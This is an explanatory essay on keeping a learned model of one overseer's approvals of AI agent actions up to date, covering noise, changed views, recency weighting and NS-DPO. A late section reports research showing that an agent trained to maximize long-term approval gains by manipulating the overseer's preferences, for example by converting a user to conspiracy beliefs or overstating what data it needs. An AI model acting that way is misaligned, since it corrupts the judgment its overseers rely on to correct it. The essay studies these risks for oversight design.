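# Updating a learned model of one person's judgments without losing the judgments that still hold

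## What an overseer model is and what an update must achieve

An overseer model predicts what one particular person, the overseer, would say about an action that an AI system proposes to take. The system must follow the overseer's approval or refusal. Each time the overseer answers, the system stores the case, the answer and the date as a label. The model learns from these labels, so the system can consult its prediction on the next case instead of asking the overseer.

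People change their minds, but a predictor fitted to last year's answers keeps giving those answers until someone updates it. New labels cover only what the overseer has had to decide lately, so an update that fits them well can make predictions worse on other matters, where the overseer's views haven't changed and no question has come up for months.

### Why predict the answer at all

The alternative, asking the person every time, takes up their time, and their answers get worse after a while. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of AI agents working on users' files, found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of them, the actions had been approved automatically, a setting some users chose to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts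 and sometimes skipping review when short of time.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports figures on this for the company's coding agent. Users approve 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code, and Anthropic published its own figures to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check (a general one, not a model of any one user). Still, the decline fits what the practitioners said. If attention falls like this, a system that asks fewer questions may get better answers to them.

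*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes two common ways to ask a person less often, which are to reuse an earlier decision or predict the next one. Reuse is simple, but a permission that someone set in advance may not fit a later context. Prediction can at least take that context into account.

A working predictor of this kind exists for one narrow type of decision, whether an AI agent may share a given piece of the user's data. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, collected decisions from 205 people. They combined a language model, which was given the user's own earlier decisions as examples, with a component that drew on data from users with similar answers. Together these predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Accuracy was 66.9% with no history for the user, and history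 from one to four queries raised it by 10.8%.

In that study, between 84.5% and 85.6% of participants allowed everything or denied everything within the entertainment and smart-home domains, while only 32.1% to 44.4% did so in shopping, finance and travel. So a person's decisions are probably easiest to predict in the domains where a mistake matters least. When participants wrongly thought some data was necessary for the task, they agreed to share it 78.2% of the time. An accurate overseer model would reproduce this error, because it is meant to predict the answer the person would give, even when that answer is unwise.

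### Agents that defer to a mentor

A more theoretical literature starts instead with an agent that hands decisions to a human "mentor" and works out when it can stop. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent that plans for the worst case among the world-models it finds plausible. The agent defers when the mentor looks likely to earn clearly more reward than its own cautious plan would.

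Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, drop the reward and have the agent only imitate. Their imitator keeps a weighted list of candidate descriptions of the person. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the leading candidates assigns to it, and asks the person with the remaining probability. Suppose two candidates remain, one giving "approve" a probability of 0.9 and "refuse" 0.1, the other giving them 0.2 and 0.8. The imitator approves with probability 0.2, refuses with probability 0.1, and asks with probability 0.7.

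Such agents ask many questions at first and then fewer and fewer, and both papers prove that the questions become rare. In a toy example in the 2021 paper, an imitator standing in for a travel agent asked on an average of about 487 of 32,768 steps. There was no client to serve on five of every eight steps, so the imitator asked about roughly 4% of the real decisions. The travel agent's habits never changed in this example.

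Both papers assume that the mentor follows a single policy from a countable set that the agent has from the start. The mentor can still change their mind under this assumption, because a policy may depend on the whole history. For example, "refuse until step 5,000, then approve" counts as one policy. If it is among the leading candidates, it disagrees at step 5,000 with the candidates that predict no change, and the imitator queries the mentor. The 2020 agent is less useful here because it bases its queries on reward, so a change of view that left the expected reward the same would not prompt a query.

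The list has to include the whole course of the person's future changes from the start. Neither design gives older answers less influence, so if the list holds only people who never change, a changed view looks like inconsistency. If it holds every possible change at every possible date, each entry starts with very little weight. Cohen and colleagues must set their threshold for taking a candidate seriously below the true candidate's starting weight. Their bound on querying then grows roughly with the fourth power of the inverse of that weight, so halving the weight raises the bound about sixteenfold. They also concede that in many contexts the true person will not be on the list.

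### From a log of labels to a predictor

Practical systems use something much simpler. When the labels are choices between two options, the standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, write as

P(a preferred to a′ | x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, a′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here x is the situation, a and a′ are the two options, and r is a score that the model learns. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Reward models, which are trained on human judgments to score how good a response or action is, commonly use this formula.

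Only differences between scores enter it. Add 10 to every score in a situation and no prediction changes, which means that pairwise choices alone can't reveal where the person draws the line between acceptable and not. For approvals and refusals the natural choice is a logistic model:

P(approve | x, a) = σ(s(x, a)).

This is the Bradley-Terry model with "do nothing" as the other option and its score fixed at zero. A positive s predicts approval and a negative s predicts refusal. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded answers most probable, which are the scores that minimize the sum of −log P(actual answer) over all labels. If a group of cases shares one score, the best-fitting score makes the group's predicted approval rate equal its recorded rate.

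Neither formula includes the date. Son and colleagues point out that a method ignoring time treats a changed view as noise in the labels and gives outdated answers as much weight as recent ones.

### A log of 1,000 labels

A made-up log shows the size of the problem. It holds 1,000 labels that one overseer gave over a year:

- 700 concern routine purchases.
- 280 concern sharing drafts outside the company. The overseer refused nine in ten of the first 200 and approved eight in ten of the last 80.
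- 20 concern deleting records. The overseer refused all of them, and all are about 50 weeks old.

Suppose the overseer would still refuse deletions today. The system cannot infer this from the log, because 50 weeks of silence are compatible with any view.

The overseer approved 20 of the first 200 labeled drafts (10%), before the change, and 64 of the last 80 (80%), after it. The logistic model, fit to the whole log with one score for drafts, predicts approval with probability 0.30 (84 of 280), which was not the overseer's approval rate at any point in the year.

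A model fit only to labels from after the change gets drafts right, at 80%. But those labels include no deletions, so the model's prediction about deletions depends entirely on what it carries over from purchases and drafts, and it may well predict approval.

### The two errors and what they cost

These two fits show the two ways an update can go wrong. It can keep a stale judgment, one that was right once but is wrong now, or lose a still-valid judgment, an old one that the overseer would still give today.

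How much harm an error does depends mostly on whether the model wrongly predicts approval or refusal. In the example, a stale refusal on drafts delays a draft or makes the overseer answer a needless question. If the overseer had instead moved from approving to refusing, a stale approval would send out a draft that nobody can recall. Similarly, losing the refusals on deletions destroys records, while losing an old approval only leads to a question.

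*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) explains why averages are misleading here. It argues that nearly all of learning theory assumes good performance later can make up for any mistake, but a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. The harm from a mistake also matters when deciding whether to act on a single prediction. Suppose an action has benefit b if the overseer would approve it and does harm c if the overseer would refuse it. Acting is better than holding back only if the predicted probability of approval exceeds c/(b + c). If a wrong deletion does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, the system should delete only when that probability is above 99%, and otherwise ask or refrain.

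The errors also differ in how soon anyone notices them. Drafts come up often, so a new answer will soon contradict a stale refusal, provided the system still refers some drafts to the person. Deletions are a rarely asked judgment, meaning one on a kind of case that seldom or never appears among new labels. If the update has turned "refuse" into a confident "approve", the system won't refer deletions to the person, and the first sign of trouble may be the missing records. Overall accuracy won't reveal much either, because deletions make up 2% of the log, and a model that got every one of them wrong could still score 98% on a test drawn from it. For this reason, evaluators keep two scores, update accuracy for matters where the person's view has changed and retention accuracy for matters where it hasn't.

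### Stability and plasticity

Plasticity is a model's ability to change its predictions when new labels warrant it, and stability is its ability to keep the predictions that new labels don't bear on. Both are desirable, but they conflict for a reason that can be seen even in a logistic model.

Let the score be a weighted sum of features of the case, s = w·φ(x), and train it in the usual way, nudging the weights after each label. If the label is y (1 for approve, 0 for refuse), the predicted probability was p and the step size is η, then the score of any other case x′ moves by

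η (y − p) φ(x)·φ(x′).

The last factor measures how much the two cases' features overlap. Drafts and deletions might share "touches company documents" and "hard to undo", for instance. To get from 10% approval to 80%, the draft score has to rise from about −2.2 to 1.4. If drafts overlap with deletions half as much as they do with one another, training on draft labels alone also raises the deletion score by half as much. A deletion score that started at −3, or about 5% approval, would end at −1.2, or about 23%. With an overlap of 0.9 instead of 0.5, predicted approval would end at 56%, and the system would predict that the person approves the deletion.

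Setting the overlap to zero would stop this interference, but it would also make the model useless for any kind of case the overseer has never judged. The model relies on shared features to carry answers on familiar cases over to new ones.

In a neural network the overlap is much harder to see or control. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the news site Transformer, explains that a network's knowledge lies in its current weights, and that teaching it something new changes those same weights and overwrites what was there. Researchers call the severe form catastrophic forgetting. Small, slow updates limit the damage but leave stale judgments in place for longer.

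### Where the evidence comes from

A direct experiment would follow one person's approvals for months, update a model of that person as their views changed, and then test the model both where those views had changed and where they had not. Wu and colleagues come closest with real individuals. They tested how well a predictor learned each person's preferences, but the predictor drew partly on other people's answers, and each participant had only one session of about 18 minutes, so the study could not test updating as preferences changed over months. Son and colleagues studied change over time, but they simulated it, for example by switching from one reward model to another partway through the labelling.

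Most of the relevant research therefore comes from neighbouring problems. Work on reward models deals with the right kind of judgment but usually pools it from many people, so an apparent change of view may only mean that different people answered. Recommender systems track individuals whose tastes drift, but they have far more data per person than an overseer would supply, and the stakes are much lower. If a film service forgets that someone likes westerns, it only makes worse recommendations. Adaptive estimation, a branch of engineering that tracks changing quantities, provides exact formulas for how fast to discard old data. Those formulas typically assume that measurements keep arriving, which isn't true of the 20 labels on deleting records.

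## Recording the labels and telling a changed view from noise

An update can draw only on what the system saved when the overseer answered. Suppose the overseer refuses in March to let the agent send a pricing draft to an outside consultant, then in June approves sending a similar draft to the same person. The overseer may have changed their mind, the consultant may have signed a confidentiality agreement since March, or the overseer may have misread one of the requests. Nobody can tell which happened unless the system saved the details of each decision.

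### What to store with each label

| What to store | What it makes possible later |
|---|---|
| Date and time | Giving old labels less weight, and seeing how long a kind of case has gone unasked |
| The full case, as the overseer saw it | Asking about the same case again, and retraining if the model's inputs change |
| Context, such as the recipient, the deadline and the state of the project | Checking whether two contradictory labels really concern the same situation |
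| The overseer's reason, in their own words | Working out which other cases the judgment covers, and when it lapses |
| Why the system asked about this case, and how likely it was to ask | Correcting for cases that seldom reach the overseer |
| What the system had shown or told the overseer beforehand | Finding answers that the system itself may have steered |

Recording when each label was made can reveal problems that the labels alone don't show. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) compares the times at which different annotators labelled the same tweet. It measures their agreement by kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all the annotators labelled within one minute, and 0.33 lower when more than a day separated them. The longest delays came in later batches, when the annotators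 were also busy with academic work, so the delay itself may not have caused the lower agreement.

The stated reason matters because it shows which cases a judgment covers. "Not until she signs the agreement" already allows for the approval in June, and a model that treated that approval as a reversal would learn the wrong lesson about other consultants. The overseer should give the reason along with the answer, because outsiders are poor at supplying it afterwards. In *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023), two researchers sorted examples into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones to try to explain why annotators' labels varied. On some tasks the two hardly agreed (κ ranged from 0.02 to 0.47), and their categories did not explain the variation.

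The log shouldn't include automatic approvals as labels, because they reflect a setting rather than a judgment. It's less clear whether a click at the end of a long session should count as a label. Given the decline in attention that Anthropic measured, the system should at least store how many prompts came before the click.

### Noise, context or a changed view

A label that contradicts an older one may be noise, meaning that the overseer's answers to the same question vary from day to day while their view stays the same. It may reflect context, meaning that the cases differ in a way the model's features don't capture. Or the overseer's view may have changed, which is the only one of these explanations that makes the older judgment stale.

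Recording the date and recipient with each label helps to distinguish a changed view from noise or a missing feature. Suppose 10 of 40 labels on drafts are refusals. If they are spread across the year and many kinds of recipients, they are probably noise. If nearly all of them concern one client, the model needs a feature for that client, and discarding the older approvals would lose judgments that still hold. If they all come after 1 September, a changed view is more likely. But if the difficult client also arrived on 1 September, the date and the client explain the refusals equally well. Asking about a draft for another client would then be more informative than collecting ten more labels on drafts for the same one.

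### How often people contradict themselves

How readily a system should suspect a changed view depends on how often people give different answers for no lasting reason. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should get the one available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 questions, including six scenarios that appeared every time, with the patients and their features reordered to make the repeats harder to recognise. The analysis covers 19 people in one study and 52 in another.

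For each repeated scenario, the researchers measured how often each person gave their own most common answer. The average was 99% or higher where nearly everyone agreed, and between 86% and 90% on the four scenarios that divided participants. Only five of the 52 people in the larger study gave the same answer every time on all six scenarios.

Haste doesn't seem to explain this, because people in the larger study spent longer on the answers that broke with their usual choice (on one scenario, an average of 13.7 seconds against 9.1). Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person and found that, on the divisive scenarios, choices were less stable when the two patients' scores were closer. This is a problem for an overseer model, because close calls also show where the person draws the line. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024)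 therefore warns that anyone who lets a system choose its own questions needs to consider how much the person's answers are likely to vary.

Disagreement between last month's overseer model and this month's is weak evidence that the overseer has changed. In the kidney study, the researchers trained a separate model on each session, and two models of the same person made the same prediction about 80% of the time on average. When they repeated this with simulated answers that followed one fixed rule perfectly, agreement was still only about 88%. Two models fitted to different batches of up to 60 labels therefore disagreed on about one prediction in eight, even with no noise and no change of view.

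Labelling work shows somewhat similar inconsistency. In *Consistency is Key*, 16 crowdworkers labelled 50 items for each of four language tasks, then labelled them again two weeks later. They gave the same answer 74.2% of the time. Abercrombie and colleagues had picked items on which earlier annotators disagreed, so ordinary material would probably give a higher figure. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023), 22 people judged whether texts were hateful, then judged them again two to eight weeks later. They gave the same answer 74.5% of the time, with individuals ranging from 20% to 92%. Random answers to a two-way question would match about half the time, so the 20% may mean that someone mixed up the answers. The study found no further decline after the first two weeks, though it had few data points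 for the longer gaps.

There is less evidence over longer periods. Six annotators in *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) rated images again after five months, and their new ratings correlated with their old ones at 0.788. Different annotators' ratings correlated with each other at about 0.67.

*Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) followed one expert, so it is closer to the case of a single overseer. The expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and assigned each segment one of seven functions, such as "disruption" or "return". They did this three times per myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The boundaries stayed fairly stable (κ of 0.47 to 0.73), but the functions did not (0.17 to 0.29), even though the expert had devised the categories. A person is more likely to waver among seven loosely defined categories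 than between "approve" and "refuse". Still, in two of the myths the same functions tended to begin one step earlier or later, so the disagreements were not the independent random error that statistical models usually assume.

None of these studies can rule out that some participants really changed their minds between sessions, so their figures for self-contradiction are better read as upper estimates of noise on the material they used.

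### Why self-consistency limits accuracy

An evaluator tests an overseer model against fresh labels, and those labels come from the same wavering person. Suppose the overseer has a settled view but departs from it in a fraction e of answers, independently each time. A model that knew the settled view perfectly would match a fresh label with probability 1 − e. Two of the overseer's own answers match with probability

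(1 − e)² + e²,

because they agree either when both follow the settled view or when both depart from it. With e = 0.1, the perfect model scores 90% and the overseer's agreement with themselves is 82%.

The disagreement rate on a retest therefore overstates the noise in a single answer. The 74.5% agreement in the hate-speech study corresponds to e of about 0.15, not 0.25, which puts the best achievable accuracy near 85%. A model can also agree with a person more often than that person agrees with themselves, because it learns from many answers and averages out some of their noise.

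In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 American adults for two hours each and used the interviews to predict their answers to the General Social Survey, a questionnaire on attitudes. Participants repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time after two weeks. The best simulation that used only a prompt, containing both interview and survey answers, reached 72.8%, and a model with further training on other participants' data reached 75.2%. The participants' own consistency is a more useful comparison than 100%, and the further-trained model is about four points below it. By the argument above, though, 79.5% is a benchmark and not a strict maximum.

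An accuracy of 75% could be close to the limit for one overseer and poor for another, and only a log with repeated questions can show which. Noise also restricts what a system may do without asking. If an overseer departs from their settled view 10% of the time, a calibrated prediction of approval never exceeds 90%, so an action that requires a 99% chance of approval always has to go to the overseer.

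### How many contradictions make a change likely

Suppose an overseer's answers are 10% noise, and before any new label arrives there is a 5% chance that their view on some matter has reversed. If it has reversed, a new label contradicts the old view with probability 0.9. If it hasn't, the label does so with probability 0.1. By Bayes' rule, each contradicting label multiplies the odds of a change by 0.9/0.1 = 9. After n of them in a row,

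odds of change = (0.05/0.95) × ((1 − e)/e)ⁿ.

The starting odds that the overseer's view has changed are about 0.053, a probability of 5%. One contradiction raises the odds to 0.47, a probability of 32%. Two contradictions raise the probability to 81%, and three raise it to 97%. If the overseer contradicts the old view once and then confirms it, the two labels cancel and the probability returns to 5%.

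| Contradicting labels in a row | 1% noise | 10% noise | 15% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 84% | 32% | 23% |
| Two | 99.8% | 81% | 63% |
| Three | over 99.9% | 97% | 91% |

The 1% column roughly matches the clear-cut kidney scenarios, and the 15% column matches the hate-speech labels. One contradiction is therefore much stronger evidence of a changed view on a clear-cut matter than on a close call, although views on clear-cut matters may also change less often. If the starting chance of a change is 0.5% instead of 5%, one contradiction at 1% noise raises it to only 33%.

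How the system should respond to a contradiction also depends on the harm and benefit of acting. Suppose a wrong action does three times as much harm as a right one does good, so the system should act only when predicted approval is above 75%. If the overseer used to approve an action, then at 10% noise one refusal lowers the predicted approval from 86% to 64%, and the system should stop taking that action. If the overseer used to refuse it, one approval raises the prediction to 36%, two raise it to 74.8%, and a third raises it to 88%, which is finally above the threshold. The system is therefore slower to grant a permission than to withdraw one, without a separate rule for caution.

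Two of the assumptions can fail. The formula treats labels as independent, but three refusals within ten minutes may all come from one bad mood or one misunderstanding, in which case they provide little more evidence than a single label. The 5% should also rise with the time since the last label. If a view has a 5% chance of reversing in any month and then stays reversed, the chance that it has reversed after a year without labels is 46%, and a single contradiction raises that to 88%. This is one reason to include the date in every record.

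### Criteria that form during the grading

The calculation assumes that the overseer has a view before anyone asks, but sometimes the overseer forms one only when asked. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes nine practitioners who used EvalGen, a tool for building automatic checks of a language model's output. They graded outputs with a thumbs up or down, and the tool looked for checks that matched their grades. For most of them, the task was to extract names of well-known entities from tweets.

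Participants' standards changed as they graded, which the paper calls criteria drift. Some added criteria when they saw a kind of bad output they hadn't foreseen, and others reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants at first rejected any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." The paper argues that more time would not have fixed this, because people were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw.

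For an overseer model, this means the earliest labels on a new kind of case may be out of date within the hour. A new version of the agent could also shift the overseer's standards by making different proposals, without changing what they care about. A study of nine people in sessions of about an hour can't show how common this is among overseers who know their work well.

One of the nine twice gave a bad grade to an output they did not think was bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades. In a log, those two grades would look like confirmations of the old standard. If the screen shows overseers their previous answers, the system should record that, because agreement is then weaker evidence of what they now believe.

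### Judgments that new labels miss

A changed view often can't produce a contradicting label, because the overseer model helps decide which questions the overseer sees. The argument so far has depended on such a label eventually appearing.

An agent that follows its overseer model stops proposing actions it expects the overseer to refuse. For example, once it has learned that the overseer refuses to share drafts outside the company, it no longer suggests sharing them, so the overseer never confirms or withdraws the refusal. If the overseer later becomes willing to share drafts, the log doesn't change and the agent keeps following the old rule. If the agent still asks before acting, it learns sooner when the overseer turns against something it does regularly, because it keeps proposing the action and is soon refused.

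Noise makes this worse because a mistaken refusal can end proposals of that kind, which leaves the mistake uncorrected indefinitely. A mistaken approval leads to more such proposals, so the overseer gets a chance to correct it if the damage isn't permanent.

The labels that do arrive are also a biased sample. If an overseer approves six of ten equally common kinds of action and refuses the other four, with 10% noise, then 42% of the agent's labels are refusals while it asks about all ten. After it stops asking about the four forbidden kinds, only 10% are. A model fitted only to the recent labels would put the overseer's approval rate at 90%, although it is still 58% across all ten kinds. The model may then predict approval for the forbidden kinds, as with deletions in the 1,000-label log.

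Such selection is ordinary. EvalGen, for example, keeps running estimates of which outputs are probably poor and uses them to choose which one the person grades next. This may use the grader's time efficiently, but the grades no longer represent the outputs as a whole. *Who Validates the Validators?* leaves open how to sample outputs so that the grades are representative.

If the system records the chance that each case had of reaching the overseer, it can partly correct for asking about some kinds of cases more often than others. If it asks about every draft but only one in twenty deletions, each label on a deletion should count twenty times in an estimate of the overall approval rate. Weighting can't correct for cases that had no chance of reaching the overseer, so the system also has to ask about some actions it wouldn't otherwise propose, including old cases. It can ask about these hypothetically,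 but hypothetical answers may differ from real ones. In the study by Park and colleagues, interviews and surveys improved predictions of people's attitudes and personality traits but not of their choices in games played for real money.

### Whether to follow every change

Even a well-documented change of view may not be one the model should simply adopt, because the system may have caused it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem with a formal model in which a person's standards can change over time, partly because of what the AI does.

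In one of their examples, Bob does not want a system to show him conspiracy theories, but if it did, he would become a believer and want more. He values the first exposure at −100 by his original standards, but once he believes, he values each further exposure at +100. A system that adds up Bob's evaluations as he makes them breaks even after two exposures and gains from the third onwards, so its best policy is to convert him. An agent would have a similar incentive if it were trained to maximize long-term approval from an overseer model that is updated to match every new label. The data-sharing study by Wu and colleagues suggests that such an agent could gain approvals just by overstating what data it needs.

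Freezing the overseer model at its first version isn't a safe alternative. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns his standards, it will keep supplying them. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns its user's wishes while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, then encourages those patterns when he might otherwise have questioned them. They call this lock-in. They compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's successive standards should count, and find that each either can allow undesirable influence or is so cautious that the system may do nothing in many settings.

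The formal structure alone isn't enough to identify bad influence, either. If the example were about exercise instead of conspiracy theories, with the same numbers, many people would welcome a system that got Bob past his initial reluctance.

Training an overseer model to predict labels gives it no incentive to change them, but training an agent to maximize the predicted approval over many steps does create that incentive. Developers could make the agent look only a short way ahead, which removes the benefit of making the overseer more agreeable later. Carroll and colleagues consider this useful but imperfect, since short horizons can create incentives for other kinds of influence.

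They respond to the impasse by pointing out that people help friends whose wishes change, mostly in ways both sides find acceptable, without any theory of which wishes have authority. They suggest that AI assistants might reach similarly acceptable compromises even if no definition of the best one exists.

An overseer model could partly achieve such a compromise by treating approvals and refusals differently. If the log records a series of arguments from the agent before a new approval, the system can wait for confirmation, ideally after the overseer has heard from someone else. It should not apply the same suspicion to a new refusal, because a system that discounted refusals it attributed to outside influence would be deciding for itself when the overseer's authority counts. This rule would not guard against an agent that talked an overseer into refusing something useful, but a needless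 refusal is usually easier to undo than a mistaken approval.

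## Weighting labels by their age

The simplest way to update an overseer model is to let newer labels count for more than older ones. This recency weighting needs only the date on each label. The system doesn't have to work out whether the overseer has changed their mind, or about what.

### Windows and discounts

A sliding window gives equal weight to the most recent w labels and ignores the rest. Exponential discounting keeps every label but multiplies its weight by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, at each step. With γ = 0.95, a label's weight falls from 1 to 0.60 after ten steps and 0.08 after 50.

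Fitting then works as before, except that each label's contribution to the loss carries its weight. The model minimizes

Σ γ^(kᵢ) × (−log P(actual answer i)),

where kᵢ is the age of label i in steps. Setting γ = 1 gives back the ordinary fit. For a sliding window, the weight is 1 inside the window and 0 outside it. For cases that share one score, the predicted approval rate is now the weighted share of approvals.

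In the 1,000-label log, the overseer approved 10% of the first 200 drafts and 80% of the last 80, and the unweighted fit predicted a 30% chance of approval. If each new draft label multiplies the weight of the earlier ones by γ, the prediction rises to about 51% with γ = 0.99 and about 79% with γ = 0.95.

The designer has to decide what counts as a step. If every new label counts, whatever its kind, draft labels age more than three times as fast as they would if only drafts counted, because drafts make up only 28% of the log. For drafts, γ = 0.95 then acts like 0.83. If labels age by the calendar, the first answers after a quiet month count for much more than they otherwise would, which makes sense if views drift whether or not anyone asks about them. Counting only labels of the same kind at least prevents many new purchase labels from removing the influence of old refusals to delete records,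 though selective forgetting addresses that danger more fully.

### How many labels a discount leaves

In a long stream, the weights add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). *QueryMarket* (2026), which studies how a learner should spend money on labels, calls this sum the effective memory size. It is 20 for γ = 0.95 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

The sum doesn't measure how precise the estimate is. If each label has variance v and the labels are independent, their weighted average has variance v × Σw²/(Σw)². An average of n equally weighted labels has variance v/n. The effective sample size is the n that makes these two equal, (Σw)²/Σw². The squared weights add up to 1/(1 − γ²), so

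effective sample size = (1 − γ²)/(1 − γ)² = (1 + γ)/(1 − γ).

This gives 39 labels for γ = 0.95 and 199 for γ = 0.99, nearly twice the memory size in each case. These figures are upper limits, so a log of 10,000 labels, discounted at 0.95 per label, gives an estimate no more precise than 39 equally weighted labels would.

### Lag against noise

Suppose the overseer has long refused nine in ten drafts and then begins to approve eight in ten. After n labels under the new view, the older labels hold a share γⁿ of the total weight, so the expected estimate is

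0.8 − 0.7γⁿ.

The estimate crosses one half when γⁿ falls below 3/7, which takes 17 labels with γ = 0.95 and 85 with γ = 0.99. The slower discount has a longer lag but gives a steadier estimate. Before the change, the standard error, the typical size of the error due to noise, is √(0.1 × 0.9/effective sample size). The table also includes sliding windows of matching precision.

| Weighting | Standard error before the change | Labels to pass 50% | Labels to pass 75% |
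|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.95 | 0.048 | 17 | 52 |
| Window of 39 labels | 0.048 | 23 | 37 |
| γ = 0.99 | 0.021 | 85 | 263 |
| Window of 199 labels | 0.021 | 114 | 185 |

The window takes longer to pass one half because labels from before the change keep their full weight until they drop out, but it finishes sooner. After 39 new labels, the shorter window contains no labels from before the change, while the discounted estimate has reached only about 71%.

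The lag is also shorter when the system withdraws a permission than when it grants one, as in the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule. Suppose again that the system acts only when predicted approval is above 75%. If the overseer moves from approving 80% of drafts to 10%, the expected estimate drops below the threshold after two labels with γ = 0.95 and after eight with γ = 0.99.

Noise also makes the system ask unnecessary questions, because the estimate can fall below 75% by chance while the overseer's true approval rate stays at 80%. This happens about 22% of the time with γ = 0.95 and about 4% of the time with γ = 0.99.

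The best γ is roughly the one that minimizes the sum of the two kinds of error. Suppose the approval rate jumps by 0.7 once every L labels. The squared error from lag, summed over the labels after a jump, is 0.49/(1 − γ²). The squared error from noise, summed over L labels, is Lv(1 − γ)/(1 + γ), with v averaging about 0.125 in this example. The total is smallest near γ = 0.88 when L is 250, and near 0.94 when L is 1,000. If changes become a quarter as frequent, 1 − γ should roughly halve.

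With a fixed γ, the estimate responds at the same speed however clear the evidence is. At γ = 0.95, three approvals in a row raise it from 10% to only 23%. After the same three approvals, the calculation with Bayes' rule, which assumed 10% noise, put the probability of a changed view at 97%. The Bayesian calculation can move faster because it assumes that the old view either still holds or has reversed, whereas discounting doesn't assume any particular kind of change.

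### Discounting in preference training

Son and colleagues apply exponential discounting to language models in a method called non-stationary direct preference optimization (NS-DPO). They start from a Bradley-Terry model in which the scores depend on the time t:

P(a preferred to a′ | x, t) = σ(r(x, a, t) − r(x, a′, t)).

They don't try to recover the scores for every past date. They want only the scores at the current step T, and they fit these to the whole log by minimizing

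L(r) = −Σ γ^(T − tᵢ − 1) log σ(r(xᵢ, aᵢ, T) − r(xᵢ, aᵢ′, T)).

Label i records that someone preferred aᵢ to aᵢ′ in situation xᵢ at step tᵢ. Labels from step T − 1, the latest in the log, have full weight. If aᵢ′ is "do nothing", this loss could train an overseer model directly.

The rest of the method comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without building a separate reward model. DPO derives the score of a response from the language model itself:

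r(x, a, T) = τ log(π(a | x)/π_ref(a | x)) + a term that depends only on x.

Here π(a | x) is the probability the model in training gives to response a, π_ref(a | x) is the probability a fixed reference model gives to it, and τ sets the scale. Subtracting one score from another cancels the last term. Training therefore makes preferred responses more probable than under the reference model, and recent preferences affect the model more than old ones.

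For the theory, Son and colleagues assume that the score is a weighted sum of d features, and they set

γ = 1 − (B/(dT))^(1/2).

T is the current time step and also the length of the log. B is an upper limit on the total drift, which is the sum of the distances between the true feature weights at each step and the next, over the whole log. The drift can come as one jump or many small moves. In the paper's synthetic test, d is 8, T is 101 and the total drift is about 3.1, so the rule gives a γ of about 0.94. As in the calculation for drafts, 1 − γ grows with the square root of the amount of change per step.

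The paper then bounds the regret, which is the average reward the best possible model would earn at step T minus what the trained model earns, both scored by current preferences. With n labels, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the regret is at most of the order of

d × B^(1/2) × n^(−1/4).

Halving this bound takes sixteen times as many labels. Four times as many would be enough if preferences never changed, because standard bounds then shrink as n^(−1/2). The proof separates the error due to noisy labels from the error due to drift. A lower γ reduces the drift error but increases a factor that multiplies the whole bound, because heavier discounting leaves less usable data.

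The bound is informative only if the total drift, B, grows more slowly than the square root of the number of labels, n. If an overseer's views drift at a steady rate, B grows in proportion to n, and the bound gets worse as the log gets longer. The rule for γ also requires knowing B in advance, and nobody knows it for a real person.

### What NS-DPO achieved in tests

The synthetic test used 20 labels at each of 100 steps. The true preferences stayed fixed for 33 steps, rotated gradually over the next 33 and then stayed fixed again. Ordinary DPO did worst on test cases from step 101. NS-DPO and a sliding window of 33 steps reached similar accuracy, but NS-DPO needed less training. The window did well because 33 steps roughly matched the final stable period, and longer windows that included conflicting labels did worse. NS-DPO was less sensitive to its setting γ, and its accuracy stayed above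 80% for any value from 0.5 to 0.97.

For the larger tests, Son and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, on three kinds of simulated drift:

- In a set of survey questions on global issues, the preferred answers moved gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO predicted more than 60% of the later preferences, and methods that ignored time predicted around 55%.
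- In a general set of prompts and responses, one reward model supplied the labels up to step 51, 66 or 81, and a different reward model supplied them afterwards. The two disagreed on between 50% and 100% of the training pairs.
- In a set of prompts chosen to provoke harmful answers, the labels first followed a score for helpfulness and later a score for safety, with either a sudden or a gradual change.

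NS-DPO beat methods that ignore time by up to about 20 percentage points when the change was recent and affected most pairs. It did about as well as ordinary DPO when the change affected 70% of pairs or fewer, and it did no worse in a test with no change. Adding the time step to each prompt, so that the language model could learn the effect of time, made no meaningful difference.
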